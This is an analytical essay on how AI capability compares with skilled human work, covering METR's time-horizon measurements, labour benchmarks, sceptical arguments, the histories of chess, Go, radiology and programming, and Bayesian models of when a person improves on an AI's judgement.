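METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with skilled people by task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

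METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form,

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half.

The time horizon, h, has risen very steeply. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days by METR's January 2026 estimate and about every four months by later ones. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4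 to GPT-5.

Succeeding at half the tasks is a low standard for most jobs. The formula p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β also gives the horizon at 80 per cent, where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is how sharply the odds fall as tasks get longer. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so t = h/4^(1/β). With β = 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. This is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, when its horizon was about an hour at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. With the same β, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a three-hour horizon at 80 per cent.

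If a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, one that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR's tasks cannot confirm a success rate that high, because a few faulty tasks would distort the estimate. Still, the calculation shows how a model that often completes two days' work could be unsafe to leave alone with a short task where mistakes would be serious.

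METR's chart shows a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. METR has few tasks that long, so one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Because this uncertainty comes from the shortage of long tasks, it isn't evidence of whether progress has slowed.

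The flat results on the Remote Labor Index challenge a basic assumption of METR's method, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption holds reasonably well in software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it does not hold for freelance work in general. A 16-hour horizon in programming does not imply any particular horizon in music or architecture, so METR's trend is not a forecast for those fields.

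### Physical work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index excluded even photography if the freelancer had to travel to a particular place. So a perfect score on all three would not show whether AI could lift patients as nurses do or rewire old houses as electricians do.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that haven't been set up for them. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household tasks in a simulation that was realistic but lacked some complications of a real kitchen, such as worn hinges, wet floors and children. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, counting partial credit.

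Self-driving cars are the main exception to AI's weakness at physical work. Stanford HAI says they are now deployed on a mass scale, with promising early safety records. But roads have markings, signs and rules that most homes and building sites lack. Even if AI could do every digital task better than people tomorrow, a large part of human work would still need people.

### The argument from trends

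People who expect AI to outperform humans at the remaining tasks usually argue from the trend. They argue that AI's measured ability has risen as developers have used more computing power and done more research, that developers will keep increasing both, and that the tasks researchers measure are a fair sample of the ones they don't. If all this is true, AI should eventually outperform people at nearly everything.

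Few people now dispute that scores have risen, but some doubt that ability has risen as much. Developers may train models on material that resembles a test, and testers may give newer models better tools. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the first models could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second agent criticising its drafts. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent therefore reflects better software and larger budgets as well as better models.

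Still, better agent software does not explain most of the progress. Sun and colleagues varied the model and the software separately and found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of software. The Remote Labor Index also keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, gives further evidence that models do not succeed only by memorising. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context, so results can depend heavily on the software around a model. Even the lower score is far above any model's score in March 2026. Once a model had worked out the rules of an environment,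 it generally needed about as many actions as a person.

Computing power and research are less certain to keep growing at the same rate. Data centres need electricity, chips and money, and each of these can run short. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) examines limits from power, chip production, training data and delays within very large computers. It concludes that training could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, with power and chips the tightest limits. The estimate doesn't cover the following decades, and it depends on investors continuing to pay. Governments can also intervene, as the US did when it restricted access to Fable 5.

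Research can partly make up for scarce hardware, because better methods get more from the same chips. Slower growth mainly delays the result. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about seven doublings. That would take 1.7 years at 89 days per doubling, or about four years at the older rate of seven months. If growth stopped completely, AI might never reach that horizon. Supply limits make early dates less credible, but they give little reason to expect AI to stall just below human ability.

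The weakest step in the argument is the claim that measured tasks represent the rest, because researchers choose tasks that they can measure. Sun and colleagues accepted copying an existing game as a task but rejected "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively. Many game designers would say that the rejected task is their actual job. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and customer service because they require contact with clients, and search-engine optimisation because its results take too long to appear. GDPval excludes tasks that require much tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot write down.

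Benchmarks left gaps even within digital work. The Berkeley group counted 13 of its 55 fields that none of 16 major earlier benchmarks covered. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks with 1,016 US occupations, and called for benchmarks with more realistic tasks that cover more occupations and skills.

Defenders of the argument can reply that researchers have already measured some supposedly unmeasurable qualities. GDPval's graders consider style and relevance as well as accuracy, the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept a design, and scores have risen on both. This is a good reply about the quality of finished products, but it doesn't help much with work that has none, such as keeping a client's trust for ten years or noticing that a team has been solving the wrong problem. The trend on other tasks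 is weak evidence that AI will do such work well, though there may be no special obstacle to its doing so.

### Could the trend run into a wall?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the present approach will fail regardless of chip supply. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), the magazine Alliancy reports that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, so a system that learns mainly from text cannot plan well in the physical world. Robots perform poorly outside structured settings, which fits this view.

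He has also argued mathematically that a language model's chance of staying on course falls quickly as its answer gets longer. The model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of staying on course. When e is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, that chance is 37 per cent.

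The formula is correct, but it applies only if a model cannot recover from its errors. Agents now run their programs, look at the results and try again. In the Remote Labor Index, having a second agent inspect the first one's work and send it back for revision improved the results. The growth in METR's time horizons is also evidence against the claim that errors always accumulate. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. But he believes that a different kind of AI could reach human-level intelligence, so his argument is about which technology will get there and when.

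Others argue that no technology will outperform people at nearly all tasks. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith claim that the human mind is a complex system of a kind that no mathematical model can capture well enough to run on a computer. If they are right, engineers cannot copy a mind. But a machine only has to produce better results to outperform people at a task, and chess programs beat every human player without copying a mind.

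In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has unlimited access to examples of human behaviour and wants to use them to create a program that behaves roughly as a person would in any situation. They prove that this problem is intractable, meaning the computation it requires grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount of hardware would be enough.

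In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. Some patterns are practically impossible to learn, but human behaviour may be full of regularities that make it much easier to learn. The theorem also concerns imitating people, so it would not rule out a machine that does the same tasks in a different way. Neither argument gives a strong reason to expect the trend to stop.

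### Testing one sceptical prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more modest sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI cannot get far ahead of people at some tasks because people are already close to the best possible performance. Some outcomes depend so much on chance that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong, which they call "irreducible error". They think trained people are near this limit in forecasting and persuasion.

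"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, but not about persuasion in general. Many summaries state these predictions more broadly.

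*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. This seems at first to refute the second half, since the debaters and fundraisers were trained and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful.

But people usually lose nothing by changing their minds after a debate, and giving to charity isn't clearly against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor made the point about charity before the fundraising result. In their 2025 essay, they discuss an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they object that people often donate voluntarily. So the fundraising result does not test the prediction as they worded it.

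AI did nearly three times as well as professional fundraisers, so the professionals cannot have been close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They could answer that people resist more strongly when an action would harm them, so the limit is lower in those cases. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A fair test would have AI and experienced salespeople try to talk participants into a plainly worse financial deal, with the researchers refunding any losses afterwards.

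The forecasting half of the prediction has had a more direct test, because an AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament with questions about current events. This is close to the task Narayanan and Kapoor named, and the AI finished ahead of many experienced people. But most human entrants compete alone, while the prediction is mainly about teams with tools, and not all the questions are geopolitical. Metaculus also rewards forecasters for answering many questions and updating their answers promptly, which favours a system that never gets tired or busy. That is an advantage for many employers, but it is not the same as better foresight.

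The prediction is only that AI won't "meaningfully" outperform people, so if people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, an AI could win repeatedly by tiny margins without proving it wrong. To refute it, AI would have to beat teams of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions, over several tournaments, by enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the forecasts. The Cup win makes that outcome more likely than it looked in 2025, but it has not yet happened in a Metaculus Cup, where the AI competes mostly against individuals.

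## What happened in chess, Go, radiology and programming

In a few fields, machines caught up with skilled people years ago, or seemed about to, so there is a record of what those people did next. The chess record is the longest. After a machine first beat the best human player, people could still improve a machine's play for at least another ten years.

### Chess after Deep Blue

For most of the twentieth century, the best chess players easily beat the best programs. In 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2, but he lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½. *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (Juul, 2010) quotes Kasparov's view that such matches "held little interest" before 1994 or after 2004, because computers went so quickly from too weak to too strong.

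Kasparov responded to his defeat by trying to play with computers instead of against them. In what he called advanced chess, both players consult a program during the game. He thought this would let players risk sharper moves, since they could check the consequences within minutes. In the first match, in León in 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, who used the program Fritz efficiently in defence, according to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Six games are weak evidence, but the result would make sense if the program caught both players' tactical mistakes and so removed much of the stronger player's advantage.

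In a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, entrants could use any combination of people and computers. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, won it with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2½–1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, and that some of the grandmasters in the event were 1,000 points stronger. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For D = 1,000 this is about three points in a thousand games, so the amateurs' own chess skill can't explain their win.

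Their account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) suggests that their method and preparation do. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, split them up to analyse separately, and then compared the evaluations of several chess programs, or engines. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. Stephen had also tested one opening in hundreds of games on the server, and it came up in the third game, the only game of the final that wasn't drawn. At one point in that game, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first and chose one that made Dobrov move his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

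HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's summary that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. People often cite this as a general law about working with AI, but one tournament whose final was decided by a single game is weak evidence for such a law. The strong computers did badly, though. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with specialised chess hardware and up to 32 processors, went out early.

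Later freestyle events gave mixed results. A team running Hydra won the second (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first of 112 entrants in a qualifying event (ChessBase, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But in the ten-player final the same machine came sixth, and Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Rajlich had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, so his win may reflect his own expertise more than what an ordinary partner could add. Still, ten years after Deep Blue's victory, a human team could finish well ahead of a powerful machine playing alone.

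Engines have since become much stronger than any person. *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) rates the best engines at about 3300, compared with a human record of 2882. The two ratings aren't quite on the same scale, because the engine ratings come from games between engines. But no grandmaster could now expect to win a match against a free engine on a laptop. Some researchers have turned to building engines that suit weaker partners.

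### Whether people still add anything to a chess engine

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for whether people can still improve on an engine's play, because players have days or weeks for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally allows them to use engines. If some players add more to an engine than others do, they should win games.

Very few finalists in the correspondence chess world championship now win any games. CCLA, the American correspondence league, has counted the results of the first 32 finals. Gian-Maria Tani, the ICCF official in charge of title tournaments, gives the results of later finals in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) and in his 2026 report of the same name.

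| World final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th, unfinished in August 2026 | 2024– | About 57 of 105 | All so far | 100% |

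The percentages understate how close the recent finals were. All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly, and the ten people who gained a point that way shared the title. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four games among the other players were decisive. Jon Edwards won that final with two more wins than losses, and he says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of the wins came from a clerical error.

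One explanation is that people no longer contribute anything. ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), a proposal from a working group, says that computers took the human factor out of correspondence chess more than a decade ago. In it, Marjan Šemrl, the 24th world champion, describes the routine as copying the position into a program, turning on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and sending in the move. To bring the human factor back, the group proposed breaking ties by how often players had correctly predicted their opponents' moves. The method separated the players in a test tournament in which every finished game was a draw. But if an opponent copies an engine's moves, the best way to predict them may be to run the same engine.

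The other explanation is that play is now so close to perfect that nothing a person contributes could show in the results. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and in a level position several moves usually keep the draw. A person who finds a better move than the engine's gains nothing if the engine's move would also have drawn. Wolff Morrow, a leading American correspondence player whom Nastasio interviewed, said in 2018 that players had effectively "solved" various openings and that top-level play was close to the point where a careful player never has to lose.

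Morrow also gave some evidence that people still mattered until then. He ranked ninth in the United States with a computer he had used since 2008, and said that copying an engine's moves could earn a decent rating but would not take anyone to the top. He had the engine analyze his own ideas and moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. The interview is not a neutral source, because it appeared on the website of ChessBase, which sells the collection of correspondence games that the interview praises.

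In one of Edwards's games, the engines of the time ranked castling and keeping an extra pawn highest, which led to a drawn ending. He found a rook move that led to a winning ending, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the world final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a particular pawn to the square he wanted. He thought he could force it one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules would have let his opponent claim a draw first. So he may well have planned further ahead than the engines and still drawn the game. He expects such chances to be rare now that engines use neural networks.

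Results among lower-rated players show that people can still affect the outcome, though not always for the better. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, analysed 149,731 ICCF games between players of similar strength and found that draws became more common as ratings rose. About 95 per cent of games between top-rated players end in draws, and weaker players draw far less often. Some probably have slower computers or spend less time on each move. Others overrule the engine when they shouldn't. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, an anonymous contributor examines a qualifying game lost through a move that even a weak engine rejects immediately.

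Both explanations imply that the top players no longer have measurable synergy with their engines, because a team that draws every game does no better than an engine that would have drawn them alone. The explanations differ on what would happen if a better move could change the result. The ICCF has started a trial event with openings that favour one side, and one participant, writing in *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), expects almost none of the games to be drawn. Wins alone won't show which explanation is right, because the favoured side could win without any human help. A proper test would need the players to take both sides of each opening and some of the entrants to be engines that nobody overrules.

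### Go and the limits of a superhuman average

In Go, the best human players fell behind much faster. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. A year later, it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Lee retired in 2019 and described AI as an entity that "cannot be defeated".

That claim turned out to be too strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays better than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned to exploit the same weakness and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

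KataGo's rating was accurate, but a rating only measures how well a program plays in the positions its usual opponents reach, and KataGo's opponents hardly ever reached the positions it misjudged. So a program can outperform every person on average and still make mistakes in some positions where an amateur would not, and those positions matter more to a team than the program's average performance.

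In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three kinds of defence against this weakness. Some protected the programs well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one, so the defences had not taught the programs to handle the underlying problem.

The weakness offers limited comfort to anyone who hopes people will catch a superhuman machine's errors. A computer found it by playing a great many games against its target, and people learned it afterwards. Professionals had played against and studied such programs for years without noticing it. The finding matters most for work in which somebody is looking for the machine's mistakes, such as fraud detection. In ordinary games between Go players, the weakness might never come up.

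### Why there are more radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. American doctors spend about five years training in radiology after medical school, so those who started in 2016 finished at about the time he expected machines to overtake them.

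Radiologists had no trouble finding work. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. They earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

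Radiology software did improve, and US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for the field by 2025, according to Mousa. Most do something narrow, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor looks at that scan first. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women used AI to sort scans by risk, so that only the riskiest got two readings. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in it. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show how well the AI would have done alone.

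There are several explanations for why jobs grew anyway, with different implications for the future. The simplest is that the software doesn't do most of the job. In a study of Vancouver hospitals, Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as advising doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. But if software took over all of the interpretation, hospitals could handle the same number of patients with about a third fewer radiologists. The other work can therefore explain why the occupation survived, but not why it grew.

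Regulation explains why hospitals seldom let programs read scans alone. Regulators have cleared most of these products as aids for a doctor, and developers need stronger evidence to get approval for unsupervised use. But ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds them completely normal, received European certification in 2022. Regulators could therefore approve unsupervised use quite suddenly for tasks where the evidence is good.

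Liability is a separate obstacle. Even after a regulator approves a program, a hospital may hesitate to use it without a doctor, since the hospital's lawyers could consider it a greater legal risk even if it made half as many mistakes as doctors. Courts and insurers know how to handle claims over tumours that doctors miss, but they have much less experience with tumours missed by a program working alone. Mousa notes that some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by AI alone.

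None of this would have created new jobs without growing demand. Populations are ageing and doctors order more scans, so hospitals can use the time that software saves to read more images. In 2025 the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, founded by the American College of Radiology, projected that Americans' use of imaging would grow by 17 to 27 per cent by 2055, depending on the type of scan. It expected the number of radiologists to grow by about 26 per cent even if training programmes did not expand. At those rates the existing shortage would mostly persist, although the institute could not know how much the software will improve.

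Hinton's prediction was therefore bad career advice, but it is much less clear that it was wrong about reading images. So far, demand for radiologists' work has grown enough to fill the time saved. If programs began saving time much faster than demand grows, and regulators let them work alone, the number of radiologists could still fall, even after ten years of warnings that did not come true.

### Programming, where the answer is still changing

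Programming resembles radiology in that writing code is only part of the job, but few regulations require a person to do it. Companies can adopt a new tool the day it comes out, so a careful study may be out of date by the time it is published.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers, who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average, provided 246 real tasks. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. In the terms of the doctor's example, AI did not even augment them. However, the developers knew their projects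 extremely well, so beginners or people working on unfamiliar code might have gained more.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Returning developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. A bigger problem was that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped them most, so the true gain was probably larger than METR's figures suggest.

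A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues reports that the developers' output doubled. This is a much larger effect than METR found, since taking 18 per cent less time on each task would raise output per hour by only 22 per cent. The tools had improved between the studies, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different measures, output and time per task. A developer who runs several AI agents at once can produce much more without finishing any single task sooner, and output can also rise because people take on work they would previously have left undone.

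More code is useful only if someone can check that it is correct, and several sources suggest that this checking is becoming the bottleneck. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the main program. Time spent on review rose by 91 per cent. AI may not have caused all of these increases, because teams that adopt it early may differ in other ways.

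Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became available. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own. Most of the gain in output came from less experienced contributors, whose work the most experienced developers then had to check.

Automated tests can do some of the checking but miss a good deal. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half. Some broke other code or did not meet the project's standards.

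People review code for now because AI got good at writing it first. AI can review code too, and if it becomes good at this, the limit will move again, perhaps to deciding what the software should do. Training a generation of programmers for review on the assumption that people will always do it would be a mistake, much as it was a mistake to tell doctors to avoid radiology.

### Why games may be a poor guide to other work

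In all four fields, people who kept working with machines did more choosing and checking. Cramton and Stephen compared chess engines, Swedish radiologists concentrated on the riskiest scans, and programmers now read code that they would once have written. Licklider proposed a similar role for people in 1960. How long people keep this role seems to depend on how often they are right when the machine is wrong, which became very rare in chess.

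But chess and Go, unlike most work, have complete rules and a result that a computer can easily check, so a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. A hospital can't treat the same patient a million times to see which diagnosis was right. Machines may therefore take much longer to master other work than they took to master Go, even with the same computing power.

A game is also a single task. Once an engine chooses better moves than a grandmaster, the grandmaster has nothing left to contribute to the game, while a radiologist outperformed at reading scans would still have other work that takes up most of the day. Chess also has a best possible result, which is almost certainly a draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and a team of a person and an engine that reaches it can't improve further. Software can nearly always be made more useful, so a person might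 keep contributing to it for longer, provided they can still tell which changes are improvements.

Chess can also make the future of work look too safe. Professional players still earn a living decades after Deep Blue because audiences want to watch people compete, and a stronger machine doesn't spoil the contest as long as nobody uses it secretly. Few customers care whether a person wrote their accounting software, so programmers can't count on similar loyalty if a machine writes it better and more cheaply.

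## Formal models of when a person improves on the machine

People could still improve a chess program's play for at least ten years after Deep Blue's victory, but the top correspondence players no longer measurably do. Mathematical models help explain why people can improve on a stronger machine for a time and what ends that period. They cover simpler tasks than chess, such as labelling a picture or estimating a number, but they show exactly what a weaker partner needs to be useful.

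### How a weaker judge can help a stronger one

A weaker judge can improve on a stronger one if the two make sufficiently different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how different the mistakes have to be. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort them into 16 categories, such as boats, bears and ovens. Most of the programs recognised some pictures that almost no person could, and people easily recognised others that the programs got wrong. The researchers then used a statistical formula to combine the answers of two judges at a time.

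In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score and chooses the highest. The right answer scores higher on average, but the scores also contain random error. Let m be the strength of the machine's signal, meaning how far the right answer's average score is above the others, measured in units of the random error. Let h be the same for the person, and let c be the correlation between their errors. The best possible combination of the two has a strength S, where

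S² = (h² + m² − 2chm) / (1 − c²).

Subtracting m² gives what the person adds to the machine:

S² − m² = (h − cm)² / (1 − c²).

This is never negative, so a perfect combination can't do worse than the machine alone. It is zero when h = cm, because the person's score is then a noisier version of the machine's. In theory an even weaker person could help, since her answers would reveal some of the error she shares with the machine, but only if someone knew the correlation very precisely.

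Suppose there are two possible answers and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time. At a correlation of about 0.33 between people and machines, as in the experiment, a person who is right 73 per cent of the time would raise accuracy to about 82 per cent. The same person would raise it to 85 per cent if her errors were unrelated to the machine's. Someone who was right only 61 per cent of the time would add nothing at a correlation of 0.33.

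The same person becomes less useful as the machine improves. If the correlation stayed at 0.33 and the machine reached 90 per cent, she would raise the result only to 90.3 per cent. If the machine reached about 97 per cent, she would add nothing.

Steyvers and colleagues set a higher standard than synergy by requiring a person and a machine to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is sensible because a second opinion may be cheaper from a program than from a person. Two equally good machines have S² = 2m²/(1 + q), where q is the correlation between their errors, about 0.71 in the experiment. Two machines that are each right 80 per cent of the time would therefore reach about 82 per cent together, and a person would have to be right at least 73 per cent of the time to be a better partner than the second machine. If the person's errors were unrelated to the machine's, 64 per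 cent would be enough.

The judges need to make different errors, but the formula also needs information about whose answer to trust in each case. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which applies the model to large language models, adds the condition that judges should be more accurate when they are more confident. In the picture experiment, asking people how confident they were raised the accuracy of mixed pairs on the most distorted pictures from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent.

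### A person who counts the same evidence twice

In most workplaces, a person, not a formula, combines her own judgement with the AI's and makes the decision, and she may use the AI's advice badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one common mistake, "correlation neglect", or treating the advice as independent of what one already knows. Suppose a doctor is worried about a patient because of a blood test, and a program warns her about the patient because of the same test. If she takes the warning as further evidence, she counts the test twice.

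The task in the model is to estimate a number, such as how severe a disease is. The loss is the square of the error, averaged over many patients. The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so that the precisions of independent sources simply add up. It has four quantities:

- t0 is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, such as how severe the disease usually is.
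- tH is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- tA is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- L is the **overlap**, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

Amin and colleagues picture evidence as a great many small clues, all equally informative. If the AI has 100 clues and the person already knows 45 of them, L is 0.45. The person and the AI both know what is common knowledge, so working alone they have these losses:

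- person alone: 1/(t0 + tH)
- AI alone: 1/(t0 + tA)

The assisted person takes an average of the usual severity, her own estimate and the AI's estimate, and weights each by its precision. This would be correct if the AI's clues were all new to her. With T = t0 + tH + tA, her loss is

1/T + 2·L·tA/T².

The first term is what she would lose if there were no overlap. The second is the penalty for overlap, because a misleading blood test pushes both estimates in the same direction and their errors don't cancel. The covariance of the two errors is L/tH. She weights her own estimate by tH/T and the AI's by tA/T, so the second term is twice the product of these three quantities, or 2·L·tA/T².

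A person who understood the overlap would make better use of the advice, but she would still get less from it than from entirely new evidence. The precision of what is new to her in the AI's estimate is

n = (1 − L)² / (1/tA − L²/tH),

and by combining the two estimates perfectly she would reduce her loss to 1/(t0 + tH + n).

Take t0 = tH = 1 and L = 0.45, and let the AI improve:

| AI precision (tA) | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person | Perfect combination |
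|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
| 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |
| 2.22 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.349 | 0.310 |

When tA is 1, the AI is exactly as good as the person, and together they do better than either does alone, even though she double-counts. When tA is 2, she still does much better with the AI than alone, but the AI alone does better than the two together. This is called augmentation without synergy.

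The **automation threshold** is the level of AI accuracy above which the AI alone does better than the assisted person. Setting their losses equal gives

2·L·tA·(t0 + tA) = tH·T.

In the example this becomes 0.9·tA·(1 + tA) = 2 + tA, whose positive solution is about 1.55. The AI therefore has to be considerably better than the person before it does better alone than with her.

Above the threshold, she still knows things that the AI doesn't, but her double-counting increases the loss by more than that knowledge could reduce it. At tA = 2, a perfect combination would lose about 0.3315, compared with 0.3333 for the AI alone. Her knowledge could therefore reduce the loss by about 0.002, while double-counting increases it by 0.031.

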